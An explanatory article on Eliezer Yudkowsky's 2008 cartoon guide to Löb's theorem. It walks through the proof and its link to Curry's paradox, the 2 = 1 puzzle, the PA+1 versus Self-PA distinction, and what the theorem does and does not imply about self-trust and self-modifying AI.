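# Eliezer Yudkowsky's popular expositions of Löb's theorem and its use in metaethics

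## What is Löb's theorem, and why did Yudkowsky explain it in 2008?

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic about what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. The German logician Martin Löb proved it in 1955. Loosely, a theory of arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable in the theory, then it is true" only if it can prove the statement itself. In August 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on artificial intelligence at the Singularity Institute in California, published a cartoon proof of the theorem on the blog Overcoming Bias. Within three days he published two essays that rely on the theorem, one about self-trust and one about what the word "right" means.

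### Proofs as numbers

The theory in the cartoon is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It consists of axioms and rules of inference. A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Two of the axioms govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(y) means the number after y. They give 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4. Anyone can check such a proof by comparing symbols, without knowing what a number is.

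PA has symbols for numbers, addition, multiplication and logic, but none that refer to proofs. In a 1931 paper, Kurt Gödel showed how to express claims about proofs anyway, by giving every sentence and every list of sentences a code number. "The number n codes a proof of the sentence with code m" is then a relation between two numbers, and a computer can decide whether it holds. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains that arithmetic has a formula for every relation a computer can decide in this way. So "some number codes a proof of X" is itself a sentence of arithmetic, which logicians shorten to □X and read as "X is provable in PA". Despite the notation, □X contains only the numeral for X's code, not X itself. For example, although 2 + 2 = 4 is about small numbers, □(2 + 2 = 4) is about whether there exists a number, probably an enormous one, with a certain very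 long arithmetical property.

A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, such as 0 = 0 together with its denial. In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a theory is consistent if there is even one sentence it doesn't prove. Soundness is a stronger requirement, because a sound theory proves only true sentences. For example, a theory whose only assumption about numbers is the axiom 1 + 1 = 3 is consistent, because nothing in it conflicts with the axiom, but it is unsound because the axiom is false.

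PA can express its own consistency in one sentence, ¬□⊥, where ¬ means "not" and ⊥ is a fixed absurdity such as "it is not the case that 0 = 0". The sentence means that PA does not prove ⊥. Soundness is harder to express, because the language of PA has no formula for "is true". The closest substitute is a separate sentence □C → C for each statement C, meaning "if C is provable in PA, then C".

### What Löb proved

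In *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, Yudkowsky draws PA as a trusted friend. His reason for the trust is empirical, since everything PA has proved so far has turned out to be true and people generalise from that. A commenter under the post pointed to a less empirical reason, which is that standard set theory proves PA is sound, though anyone who relies on that proof has to trust set theory. Gödel had already ruled out a general proof of PA's soundness within PA itself. Even if such a proof existed, it would offer limited reassurance, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The cartoon then asks about special cases: for which statements C can PA prove □C → C?

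Löb's answer is that PA can do so only for statements it already proves. In symbols, with "PA ⊢ X" meaning that PA proves X:

If PA ⊢ □C → C, then PA ⊢ C.

The converse is trivial, because a theory that proves C also proves "if X, then C" for any statement X. So PA proves □C → C for exactly those C that it proves. The "if" part of the theorem, which Yudkowsky calls the Löb hypothesis, requires that PA *prove* the conditional, not just that the conditional be true. If PA is sound, all these conditionals are true, but PA does not prove most of them.

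Yudkowsky's first example is 1 + 2 = 5. Unless PA is inconsistent, it cannot prove "if PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5", although this seems like the minimum we would expect from a trustworthy theory. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved that statement, it would also prove 1 + 2 = 5, which contradicts its proof that 1 + 2 is 3 and not 5.

The second case is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If PA could prove that any PA proof of the conjecture would be correct, then by Löb's theorem PA would prove the conjecture itself. It is easy to show from outside PA that any such proof would be correct, assuming that PA is consistent. If the conjecture were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and PA could confirm this with a finite calculation, which would contradict a PA proof of the conjecture. But PA cannot prove its own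 consistency, so this argument does not provide the PA proof that Löb's theorem requires.

Readers of the cartoon had trouble with the "if" in these sentences. A commenter, J Thomas, compared PA to a fortune-teller who says only true things. She will say "if I tell you the sky is clear, then it is clear" only on clear days, because she refuses to discuss what she would say in other weather. On this view there is little mystery, because PA proves no falsehoods and so nobody could show what it would be like if it did. The analogy correctly predicts which of these sentences PA proves, but gives the wrong reason. Another commenter replied that J Thomas was using the "if" of hypothetical situations, whereas in logic "if A then B" means only "not A, or B". In that sense, the conditional about 1 + 2 = 5 is true because PA never proves 1 + 2 = 5. Set theory can prove the conditional, but PA cannot,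 because it has no proof that the first half is false.

The blog post that carried the cartoon, also titled *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, summarizes the result by saying that a mathematical system "cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent". Some readers objected to this wording from the start, and in 2023 someone wrote a LessWrong post asking about it. The wording is defensible as a corollary, because a theory that proved □C → C for every C would, by Löb's theorem, prove every C and so be inconsistent. The theorem itself is stronger because it applies to each sentence separately. A theory can prove □C → C for a given C only if it also proves C.

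### Henkin's question and Gödel's second theorem

Löb was answering a question that the American logician Leon Henkin had raised in 1952. Gödel had constructed a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G, so G amounts to "G is not provable". If PA is consistent, it does not prove G. The same technique yields a sentence H for which PA proves H ↔ □H, so H amounts to "H is provable". Henkin asked whether PA proves H.

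The definition of H alone does not settle whether PA proves H. If PA proves H, then □H and H are both true, and if it does not, both are false, so either case fits the definition. Löb's theorem shows that PA does prove H. Half of the equivalence that defines H is □H → H, which PA proves, and this is the theorem's hypothesis with H in place of C.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, follows just as quickly, as LessWrong's wiki also notes. Let C be the absurdity ⊥. Löb's theorem then states that if PA ⊢ □⊥ → ⊥, then PA ⊢ ⊥. Saying that □⊥ implies an absurdity is a way of denying □⊥, so □⊥ → ⊥ is the consistency statement ¬□⊥. Hence if PA proves its own consistency, it proves an absurdity and is inconsistent. Gödel had announced the result in 1931 and proved it differently, using the sentence G.

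The second theorem also gives a less artificial example of a consistent but unsound theory: PA with the added axiom □⊥, which means "PA proves an absurdity". If the enlarged theory were inconsistent, PA would prove ¬□⊥, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So the enlarged theory is consistent, although its new axiom is false. Löb's theorem also holds for theories that contain PA, so adding axioms to PA does not avoid it.

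### How the theorem reached Yudkowsky's readers

Near the end of the cartoon's comment thread, a commenter quotes Yudkowsky from an October 2004 exchange on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. In *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, Yudkowsky (2004) raised a concern about the Gödel Machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it finds a proof that the rewrite would increase expected utility. Yudkowsky argued that to replace its proof checker, the machine would have to prove that if the new checker accepts P, then P. Löb's theorem restricts such proofs when the new checker is as strong as the old one.

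Wei Dai, another member of the list, thought the worry was misplaced because the machine only needs to prove that the new checker accepts the same theorems as the old one. Yudkowsky answered that doing the same thing faster is an improvement only if the thing was worth doing, and imagined a machine that keeps pressing a button that gives it electric shocks. In the same thread, Ames (2004) mentioned the "Santa Claus Paradox", which appears four years later in the cartoon as a companion to the proof.

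Yudkowsky had been thinking about the theorem for years before the cartoon appeared on 17 August 2008. He mentions the AI problem in only one bracketed sentence of *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, noting that being unable to trust a proof system just like oneself may be an issue for self-modifying AIs. He explained that he and Marcello Herreshoff had doodled the theorem because they wanted to see its truth at a glance. He also thanked Herreshoff and the Swedish logician Torkel Franzén, whose website had a written proof. At least one reader worked from that proof because the drawings spread the argument over too much space. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff later developed the idea in the bracketed sentence into a research paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), which addresses what they called the Löbian obstacle.

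The post does not mention morality, but Yudkowsky published it during a long series on that subject, which his readers were failing to understand. He writes that learning logic first taught him to distinguish a statement, its truth, its quotation, a proof of it, and a proof that it is provable. The post ends by asking readers to find the flaw in a derivation of 2 = 1 that depends on blurring those levels. When two readers, Douglas Knight and Larry D'Anna, found the faulty step, he commented that he had guessed neither would be among the objectors to his metaethics, his theory of what moral words mean. D'Anna replied that he liked it just fine. Two readers prove very little, but the remark shows that Yudkowsky thought the puzzle trained a skill readers needed to follow his metaethics, that of keeping such levels apart.

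Yudkowsky's *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* followed on 19 August 2008 and made the connection explicit. He had tried without success to explain morality as a "computation" and then as an "abstracted idealized dynamic". He now suspected that his own understanding rested on distinctions he had picked up from playing with PA. *No License To Be Human*, on 20 August, applied these distinctions to the argument about what "right" means. LessWrong's *Original Sequences*, an index of his essays, places the two posts 36th and 37th of the 38 in the metaethics series, which does not include the cartoon.

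*Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, an edited selection of Yudkowsky's essays published as an ebook in 2015, leaves out all three posts. Its part on *Value Theory* includes several posts that appeared near them, such as *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* and *Morality as Fixed Computation*. The book therefore presents the moral theory without the logic that Yudkowsky had come to think it needed.

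### The cartoon as a teaching text

The cartoon spread more widely than the essays. On 18 August, the day after it appeared, a reader called Psy-Kosh recommended it on a mailing list for the programming language Scheme, and Russell (2008) forwarded the message to Haskell programmers on the 19th "for some enjoyment in mathematical logic". Yudkowsky (2008), in *Lob's Theorem*, licensed the cartoon for anyone to copy if they credit him and do not change the text.

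The cartoon became a standard reference on LessWrong. Posts that link to it include two for newcomers from October 2010, *Math prerequisites for understanding LW stuff* and *References & Resources for LessWrong*, a primer on decision theory (2012), and a version of the proof in Haskell (2014). In August 2012 the site put the cartoon up for discussion again in a series revisiting the old essays, followed by *[SEQ RERUN] You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*. According to LessWrong's wiki, the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses was a common prerequisite in study guides at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute was later named, from about 2011 to 2016.

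It is harder to say how well the cartoon teaches. Some commenters reconstructed the proof from the drawings in a few lines of their own. Another wrote that they were giving up after hours on the puzzle and that the comments made no sense to them either. In November 2022, a LessWrong post posed the open technical problem of finding a different proof of the theorem that would make for an easier cartoon guide.

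## How does the cartoon prove the theorem, and how does the proof avoid Curry's paradox?

The cartoon's proof closely resembles a fallacious argument that would prove any claim, such as that Santa Claus exists. Yudkowsky mentions this argument only briefly, but the real proof is easiest to understand by starting there.

### The Santa Claus sentence

Let S be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." The argument runs as follows.

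1. Suppose that S is true.
2. Then things are as S describes them: if S is true, then Santa Claus exists.
3. By lines 1 and 2, Santa Claus exists.
4. Line 3 followed from supposing that S is true. So, without supposing anything, if S is true, then Santa Claus exists.
5. Line 4 is just S again, so S is true.
6. By lines 4 and 5, Santa Claus exists.

The same argument works with any other claim in place of the one about Santa Claus. Philosophers call this Curry's paradox, after the American logician Haskell Curry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017), Curry's 1942 version concerned properties, and versions about true sentences first appeared in 1955.

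Apart from ordinary reasoning with "if", the argument uses two principles about truth. It moves from "S is true" to S between lines 1 and 2, and from S to "S is true" between lines 4 and 5. Both moves look harmless, since "snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white. The proof of Löb's theorem has a weaker counterpart for each move.

### A sentence about its own provability

The Löb sentence L is the Santa Claus sentence with "provable in PA" in place of "true". It says "if I am provable in PA, then C", where C can be any statement of arithmetic. PA has no word for "I" or "this sentence", so L has to refer to itself by description, using Gödel's trick of substituting a formula's code number into the formula itself.

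Consider a template with a blank, marked a: "If the sentence you get by putting the number a into template number a is provable, then C." Suppose that the template's own code number is 57. Now put 57 into the blank:

"If the sentence you get by putting the number 57 into template number 57 is provable, then C."

Putting 57 into template number 57 produces the sentence just displayed, so that sentence refers to itself, although it contains only a number and a recipe for substitution. PA can carry out the substitution too, so it proves that L is equivalent to □L → C. Constructing L in this way doesn't prove L.

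If PA had a formula for "is true" that obeyed both truth principles, the same trick would produce the Santa Claus sentence inside arithmetic, and PA would prove every sentence. So if PA is consistent, it has no such formula.

### The ten steps

Besides L and the Löb hypothesis, the proof needs three facts about provability, which the cartoon labels A1 to A3.

- A1: if PA proves X, then PA proves □X. PA can reproduce the check that a computer would make of the proof.
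- A2: PA proves □X → □□X. This is A1 again, but now as a statement that PA itself proves.
- A3: PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). Given a proof of "if X then Y" and a proof of X, you can join them and add Y at the end.

The remaining rules are ordinary logic. Modus ponens (MP) derives Y from X and X → Y. Rule B1 derives X → Z from X → Y and Y → Z. Rule B2 derives X → Z from X → Y and X → (Y → Z).

PA proves every line in the table, given the hypothesis in step 2. The cartoon shows the steps as pictures, and the symbols follow a transcription that Larry D'Anna posted in the comments.

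| Step | PA proves | In words | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □L ↔ □(□L → C) | L is provable exactly when "if L is provable, then C" is provable | construction of L |
| 2 | □C → C | if C is provable, then C | Löb hypothesis |
| 3 | □(□L → C) → (□□L → □C) | if "□L → C" and □L are both provable, so is C | A3 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □C) | if L and □L are both provable, so is C | 1, 3, B1 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | if L is provable, then □L is provable | A2 |
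| 6 | □L → □C | if L is provable, then C is provable | 5, 4, B2 |
| 7 | □L → C | if L is provable, then C | 6, 2, B1 |
| 8 | □(□L → C) | step 7 is itself provable | 7, A1 |
| 9 | □L | L is provable | 8, 1, MP |
| 10 | C | C | 9, 7, MP |

The cartoon cites only step 1 and modus ponens for step 9, mistakenly leaving out step 8, as at least two readers noticed. Step 1 gives "if □(□L → C), then □L", and step 8 supplies the "if" part.

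Steps 3 to 6 follow a short argument that *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955) gives in words before formalising it. Suppose PA proves L. Then by A1 it also proves □L. But L amounts to □L → C, so PA proves C as well. This argument can be carried out within PA, and the result is step 6.

Up to that point, the proof has listed the Löb hypothesis as step 2 but has not used it. The LessWrong post *Löb's Lemma* recommends separating this part of the proof for that reason. It also proves the converse of step 6, so L is provable exactly when C is. That fits the intuition that L has almost no content apart from the C at its end. The proof takes six more lines after step 6.

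Step 7 uses the hypothesis to get from "C is provable" to C. This step is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L. Steps 8 to 10 use that fact to derive C, much as lines 5 and 6 of the Santa Claus argument used line 4.

### Truth and provability side by side

| | Santa Claus argument | Löb's proof |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence | if S is true, then Santa Claus exists | if L is provable, then C |
| Removing "true" or □ | from "X is true" to X, for every X | from □C to C, by hypothesis, for this C only |
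| Adding "true" or □ | from X to "X is true", for every X | from X to □X, only once PA has proved X |
| Result | Santa Claus exists | C, if the hypothesis holds |

Without the hypothesis, Löb's proof stops at step 6, "if L is provable, then C is provable". A comment under *Löb's Lemma* points out that this differs slightly from L itself, which ends in C rather than □C. In the Santa Claus argument, the corresponding step is automatic, because we can go from the truth of a claim about Santa Claus to the claim itself. PA can't in general go from □C to C, so Löb's theorem can be read as a precise account of when the paradoxical argument works for provability, namely whenever PA proves □C → C.

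Löb noticed the connection in his 1955 paper, which ends by deriving an arbitrary A from the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A". He adds that the derivation never uses the word "not", so it can also test the consistency of formal systems that have no symbol for negation. In footnotes, he credits the journal's referee with the idea and with suggesting the general theorem. An earlier version of the paper had dealt only with Henkin's sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the referee is now known to have been Leon Henkin, and Löb doesn't mention Curry.

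Gödel started from a paradox, the liar's "this sentence is not true", and replaced truth with provability to get a theorem. Löb's paper went the other way, from a theorem to a paradox. The logician Johan van Benthem called this a "strange anti-parallel", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Curry's Paradox* recounts.

Most logicians accept Löb's proof and blame the paradox on the unrestricted truth principles. The philosopher Graham Priest, in an essay for Inference (2021), agrees that the two arguments share a structure but is less comfortable with this diagnosis. On the standard view, some instances of the truth principles are false, but every instance of □C → C is true if PA is sound. Priest thinks a good theory of arithmetic ought to prove all instances of □C → C, since to prove something is to establish it. Some step of Löb's proof would have to fail in such a theory.

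Theories like this exist. Priest describes some that prove every truth of arithmetic and every instance of □C → C. They also prove some contradictions, but their logic keeps these from implying everything else. In these theories, modus ponens is no longer valid for the "if" of ordinary mathematics. Nobody knows whether they prove Henkin's sentence. They are a real alternative, but few mathematicians would give up modus ponens to use them, and they don't affect the cartoon, which is about PA with its usual logic.

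### The puzzle: 2 = 1

The puzzle that follows the cartoon depends on the deduction theorem, a standard result: if PA with H as an extra axiom proves F, then PA alone proves H → F. Line 4 of the Santa Claus argument was an informal step of the same kind. Yudkowsky argues as follows.

1. By Löb's theorem, whenever we have □C → C, we can prove C.
2. So, by the deduction theorem, (□C → C) → C.
3. In logic, (X → Y) → Y implies "if not X, then Y". So ¬□C → C, which means that every statement without a proof is true.
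4. I cannot prove that 2 = 1.
5. Therefore 2 = 1.

Line 3 is correct, though it worries many readers. If X is false, then X → Y is automatically true, so Y follows from (X → Y) → Y.

Other readers blamed line 4, because PA can't prove that 2 = 1 is unprovable without proving its own consistency. This is true, but if PA is consistent, then 2 = 1 is in fact unprovable, whether or not PA can prove so. If line 3's conclusion were true for every C, then 2 = 1 would be true as well, so the mistake has to come before line 4.

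D'Anna found the flaw in the step from line 1 to line 2. Löb's theorem applies when PA *proves* □C → C, but the deduction theorem needs a proof of C from PA with □C → C added as an axiom. The phrase "whenever we have" in line 1 makes these two conditions easy to confuse.

Yudkowsky wanted a more exact answer to why the cartoon's ten steps, which seem to lead from □C → C to C, aren't the proof that the deduction theorem needs. We can check by adding □C → C to PA as an axiom and going through the steps again. Steps 1 and 3 to 6 still hold, because PA proves them without the new axiom. Step 2 is now an axiom, and step 7, □L → C, follows as before.

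Step 8 fails. It uses A1 to pass from □L → C to □(□L → C), but □ means "provable in PA", and A1 applies only to what PA proves by itself. This time the proof of step 7 used the extra axiom, so we have no reason to think PA alone can prove that step. D'Anna objected that no rule of first-order logic allowed step 8. Douglas Knight had already identified it as the flaw.

The puzzle's case, where C is 2 = 1, shows what goes wrong. PA proves that 2 = 1 is false, so the extra axiom □(2 = 1) → 2 = 1 amounts to "PA does not prove 2 = 1", which means that PA is consistent. For the same reason, L amounts to "L is not provable", which makes it Gödel's sentence G. With consistency as an axiom, step 7 correctly concludes that PA does not prove G. Step 8 would add that PA proves this conclusion, and step 9 that PA proves G. Both claims are false if PA is consistent.

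Reading □ as "provable in PA with the extra axiom" would not repair the proof. Step 8 would then be valid, but step 7 would fail. Step 7 would need the principle that if the *enlarged* theory proves C, then C, but the extra axiom covers only proofs in PA.

Rice, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky's Löb's theorem puzzle*, works through the enlarged theory in the same way and finds the gap at step 8. Filling it would require X → □X, meaning that every truth is provable, which Gödel showed is false. Logicians have had trouble with the same point, and some have claimed that the deduction theorem fails for modal logic, the family of logics from which the □ notation comes. Hakli and Negri (2010), in *Does the deduction theorem fail for modal logic?*, argue that the deduction theorem holds if the rule corresponding to A1 applies only to results that don't depend on assumptions.

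One commenter objected that nobody should have to name a step in a valid proof to explain how someone has misused the theorem. That seems fair, since D'Anna's first answer already shows that line 2 doesn't follow from line 1. Step 8 answers the further question of why the proof of Löb's theorem doesn't also prove the stronger claim that the puzzle needs.

The correct statement inside PA keeps both outer boxes:

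PA ⊢ □(□C → C) → □C.

This is Löb's theorem, written as a sentence that PA proves. One can't drop the box from each side, because "if PA proves X, then PA proves Y" doesn't imply "if X, then Y". X might be true but unprovable. For example, if PA is consistent and C is 2 = 1, then □C → C is true but PA can't prove it.

The puzzle's reasoning about "not X" yields something true if it starts from the correct formula. If PA proves that C is unprovable, then it proves □C → C, so by Löb's theorem it proves C. So if PA is consistent, it never proves that any statement is unprovable, not even a plainly false one like 2 = 1.

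The puzzle's formula (□C → C) → C, however, is false for some statements C. Let C be the absurdity ⊥. Since □⊥ → ⊥ is PA's consistency statement, the formula becomes "if PA is consistent, then ⊥", which means PA is inconsistent. A commenter who had defended ¬□C → C as a theorem of PA withdrew the defence after another pointed out that PA would then prove its own inconsistency. A consistent theory can do this, as the example of PA with □⊥ as an axiom showed, but a sound one can't.

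### An easier cartoon?

In *Open technical problem*, posted on LessWrong in November 2022, the mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch called the cartoon the best attempt to make the theorem intuitive but "still quite confusing", and blamed the sentence L. People are used to documents that refer to themselves, as when an essay mentions its own aim, but a single sentence that refers to itself seems odd. Critch wanted a proof that refers to itself as a whole, just as a quine, a program that prints its own source code, contains a description of itself.

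Such a proof might begin by stating that it is itself a proof of C. That would imply that C is provable, and C would then follow from the Löb hypothesis. The opening line is the problem, because a proof can't contain a complete check of itself. The check would have to contain a check of the check, and so on without end. The proof therefore still needs L, or something equivalent to it.

A reader suggested replacing "this very proof" with the code number of the usual proof of Löb's theorem. That gives a valid argument, but Yudkowsky objected that it wouldn't make for a simpler cartoon, because readers who noticed missing steps or circular premises would have to work through Löb's theorem before they could follow the simplified version. Critch agreed that this would be cheating, since the usual proof still contains L.

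Another commenter doubted that any version could avoid the problem, because the hard part of Löb's theorem is giving a proof access to its own code. Critch expected a complete self-referring proof to need much of the same machinery, plus some more, but still thought it would help people who find L baffling.

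## Does the theorem show that you cannot trust your own reasoning?

*You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* opens with an apparent contradiction. Nobody has found PA proving a false statement, or first-order logic, the kind of logic PA uses, leading from true premises to a false conclusion. So it should be safe to add □C → C to PA for every sentence C. But Löb's theorem seems to imply that the enlarged theory proves everything, which is puzzling if PA is trustworthy and the added premises are true.

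Yudkowsky's answer is that it doesn't. Two different theories fit the description "PA plus trust in its proofs", and only one of them collapses.

### PA, PA+1 and Self-PA

PA+1 is PA with the added axioms "if PA proves C, then C", one for each sentence C. Self-PA instead has the axioms "if Self-PA proves C, then C".

Take 1 + 2 = 5 as the sentence C. Löb's theorem holds for PA+1 too, but its hypothesis would then be "if *PA+1* proves that 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5". The axiom in PA+1 is only about proofs in PA, so the theorem doesn't apply. (The 2 = 1 puzzle added one axiom of this kind to PA, and Löb's proof failed at step 8 for the same reason.) In Self-PA, the axiom is exactly the theorem's hypothesis. Self-PA therefore proves that 1 + 2 = 5, and every other sentence in the same way.

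PA+1 has theorems that PA lacks. When C is ⊥, the new axiom is PA's consistency statement, which PA+1 therefore proves in one line and PA can't prove. This answers an objection Yudkowsky imagines from a reader, that PA+1 only makes PA's self-trust explicit because PA already accepts whatever it proves.

| Theory (assuming PA is sound) | Added axioms, for every C | Proves that PA is consistent? | Proves its own consistency? |
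|---|---|---|---|
| PA | none | no | no |
| PA+1 | if PA proves C, then C | yes | no |
| Self-PA | if Self-PA proves C, then C | yes | yes, along with everything else |

Yudkowsky explains the extra strength of PA+1 through nonstandard models, which satisfy all of PA's axioms but contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. In some of these models, an extra element satisfies PA's formula for "codes a proof of ⊥", although no real proof exists. PA+1 rules those models out, so it describes the natural numbers slightly better than PA does.

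If PA is sound, every new axiom of PA+1 is true, so PA+1 is sound too. The axioms of Self-PA have no such support, because they are about Self-PA itself, a theory that nobody had experience with, even though it looks much like PA.

Trusting a different, fixed theory can also lead to inconsistency. Let U be the consistent but unsound theory discussed above, PA with □⊥ added. U proves that PA proves ⊥ and, since U contains PA, that U itself proves ⊥. U+1 adds to U the axioms "if U proves C, then C", as PA+1 does for PA. U+1 therefore proves ⊥, so it is inconsistent even though U is consistent and the new axioms are about U rather than U+1. PA+1 is consistent because PA is sound.

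### Writing Self-PA down

It isn't obvious that Self-PA exists as a proper theory, because its axioms mention the theory that they are supposed to define. The comments under the post raise this as a puzzle, and a user called solovay posted a construction. Let S(x) be the arithmetical formula for "x is the code of a sentence, and PA plus that sentence is consistent". Gödel's technique for self-reference yields a sentence Φ such that PA proves

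Φ ↔ S(the code of Φ).

Loosely, Φ means "PA plus this sentence is consistent". Let T be PA with Φ as an extra axiom. T proves Φ, so T proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T is therefore inconsistent. Since adding Φ to PA leads to a contradiction, PA proves the negation of Φ.

Solovay's T is weaker than Yudkowsky's Self-PA. Its extra axiom states only that T is consistent, whereas Self-PA has axioms stating that everything it proves is true. One can build Self-PA with the same trick, by writing a formula that describes a list of axioms, some of which refer to that list. But the consistency axiom alone is enough to make T inconsistent.

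### Three calculators

Yudkowsky compares PA, PA+1 and Self-PA to three calculators. PA is like an ordinary calculator, which computes 2 + 3 when someone presses "2 + 3" and answers 5. PA+1 is like a simulating calculator, which computes what the ordinary one would answer, perhaps by modelling its transistors, and so also answers 5. Self-PA is like a self-predicting calculator, which computes what it will itself answer, so any answer it gives, even 54, is correct.

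The comparison does show why reasoning about a reasoner isn't always circular. But the self-predicting calculator gives a single answer, and any answer would be correct, so there is no contradiction. Self-PA proves that 2 + 3 is 5, that it is 54, and that it is neither. The calculator has too few constraints because it has stopped doing arithmetic, while Self-PA keeps all of PA's arithmetic and adds too much to it. Henkin's sentence H, "H is provable", is a closer match for the calculator because its definition also fits either answer.

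The comparison to a simulating calculator also understates what PA+1 can do, because PA+1 proves sentences that PA cannot, while the simulating calculator gives only the answers the ordinary one would. Yudkowsky notes that the simulating calculator might answer faster than the ordinary one, if it can show that some quicker calculation gives the same results. PA+1 can similarly go from "PA proves C" to C without the proof itself.

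### Is the slogan right?

Yudkowsky sums up the theorem by saying that a system can't assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent. One commenter on his cartoon post called this misleading, arguing that a formal system has no notion of truth beyond how sentences behave in its proofs. That argument can't be right as it stands, because the false axiom of U behaves just like a true one in every proof.

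*Why do the Sequences say that “Löb’s Theorem shows…”?*, a question from 2023, raises a different complaint. The asker accepted that a theory can't prove its own soundness, but took the slogan to mean something worse, that a system becomes inconsistent if it even tries to assert its soundness. The asker worried that a person or an AI hoping to improve itself might then refuse to vouch for its own reasoning and defer to authority. Another user replied that the slogan follows directly from Löb's theorem, because if a theory refutes a sentence but also asserts that the sentence is true if the theory can prove it, then the theory must prove the sentence too.

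The reply is correct, but "assert" can mean several things here, and the asker was right to want them distinguished. A theory can be sound without containing any claim about soundness, as PA presumably is. PA can prove its own soundness only one sentence at a time, and only for sentences it proves anyway. Someone can also add soundness as an axiom. Adding the soundness of PA to PA gives PA+1, which is fine. The result is Self-PA only when the axiom covers the enlarged theory. The slogan is true of theories that prove, or take as an axiom, that they are *themselves* sound, but it gives nobody a reason to avoid asserting that PA is sound.

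Even people who know the theorem well make mistakes about this. The LessWrong post *escaping the loebian obstacle* states that if you take a logic L and add the belief that L is sound, Löb's theorem makes the result inconsistent. A commenter replied that this would happen only if the added belief was that L and the belief itself were sound together.

Soundness and consistency are also easy to confuse. The post *Löb’s theorem simply shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness* originally had "consistency" in place of "soundness", until the user Oscar_Cunningham corrected it. Its author then tried to show that the two are equivalent, arguing that if PA proves a false statement p, then "not p" is true, so PA also proves "not p" and is inconsistent. This argument fails because the truth of "not p" does not imply that PA proves it. Another reader thought the theorem was more useful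 as a tool than as a limit, because when you are trying to prove C in PA, you may assume that C is provable.

### From theories to people

Yudkowsky advises readers to trust a thought because it follows particular trustworthy rules, never just because it is their own. He says that for anything they believe, they should be able to point to an argument within a framework, meaning a fixed set of premises and forms of argument.

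This is mostly good advice, though a little too strict. I may remember that a theorem is true but have forgotten every step of its proof, and my belief is then most of my evidence for it. This is still closer to PA+1 than to Self-PA, because I am relying on an earlier self who checked the proof rather than on whatever I happen to think now.

Löb's theorem doesn't show that people can't trust their own reasoning, because people don't meet the conditions its proof requires. Besides trusting its own beliefs, the reasoner must believe all their consequences, be aware of each belief, and know that it has this awareness. Belief must also be all or nothing. But a careful author can believe every sentence in a book and still expect the book to contain a mistake. Those beliefs contradict each other, so together they imply every claim, including that Santa Claus exists, yet the author doesn't come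 to believe in Santa Claus. People also usually believe something weaker about themselves than "if I believe C, then C". The LessWrong post *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* puts it as "things I believe are probably true".

Yudkowsky calls the connection an analogy and concedes that Löb's theorem may not apply directly. The word "provably" in his title is therefore too strong for his argument.

The logician Raymond Smullyan had been more careful about this. His puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987) replaces theories with idealised people and spells out how each of them reasons. Many of the puzzles take place on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose a native tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I am a knight." The visitor is perfectly logical and believes that all his own beliefs are true. He reasons:

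1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then, since my beliefs are true, he is one.
2. But then his statement is true, so I never believe that he is a knight, which contradicts line 1.
3. So I will never believe it. That is just what he said, so he is a knight.

The visitor now believes the native is a knight, which makes the native's statement false and the native a knave. The visitor's faith in his own accuracy has led him into error. A visitor without that faith can stay undecided, in which case the native is a knight and the visitor never finds out.

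Smullyan calls a reasoner modest if he believes "if I believe C, then C" only when he already believes C. Löb's theorem then becomes the result that every sufficiently logical and self-aware reasoner is modest.

But another of the puzzles ends well. A visitor with rheumatism has heard from his doctor that the island's cure will work if he believes it will, which is the Löb hypothesis. In one version a native then tells him, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, then the cure will work", which serves as the Löb sentence L. The visitor reasons his way to believing in the cure, and if the doctor was right, it works. Trusting one's own belief about a single claim can therefore be harmless, though it does mean that an ideal reasoner ends up believing the claim.

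### Induction and the Anti-Inductors

Our most basic methods of reasoning are the hardest case for Yudkowsky's advice. He admits that he relies on induction (expecting the future to resemble the past) when he concludes that induction usually works, and on Occam's Razor (preferring simpler explanations) when he endorses it. He tried to show that reasoning this way was inconsistent but couldn't, and he suspected that it might be valid.

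*No License To Be Human* takes up the problem a day later. Five people who explore a city and map its streets accurately will produce maps that agree, but so will one person who invents a map at home and copies it four times. In the same way, a mind can agree with itself completely and still be wrong. Yudkowsky's example is the Anti-Inductors, who think a coin is less likely to land heads each time they see it land heads. Their predictions keep failing, but they keep using the method because, by their own rule, its past failures make it more likely to work next time.

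So if induction is better than anti-induction, this can't be because it approves of itself. Yudkowsky thinks humans were lucky that evolution gave them rough instincts for induction and simplicity that were good enough to improve on. A mind that was wrong from the start would have nothing to repair itself with. The Anti-Inductors may say the same about their own instincts, and he replies simply that they are wrong. He trusts induction and Occam's Razor specifically, not whatever method a mind happens to find coherent. He hopes this makes him PA+1 rather than Self-PA.

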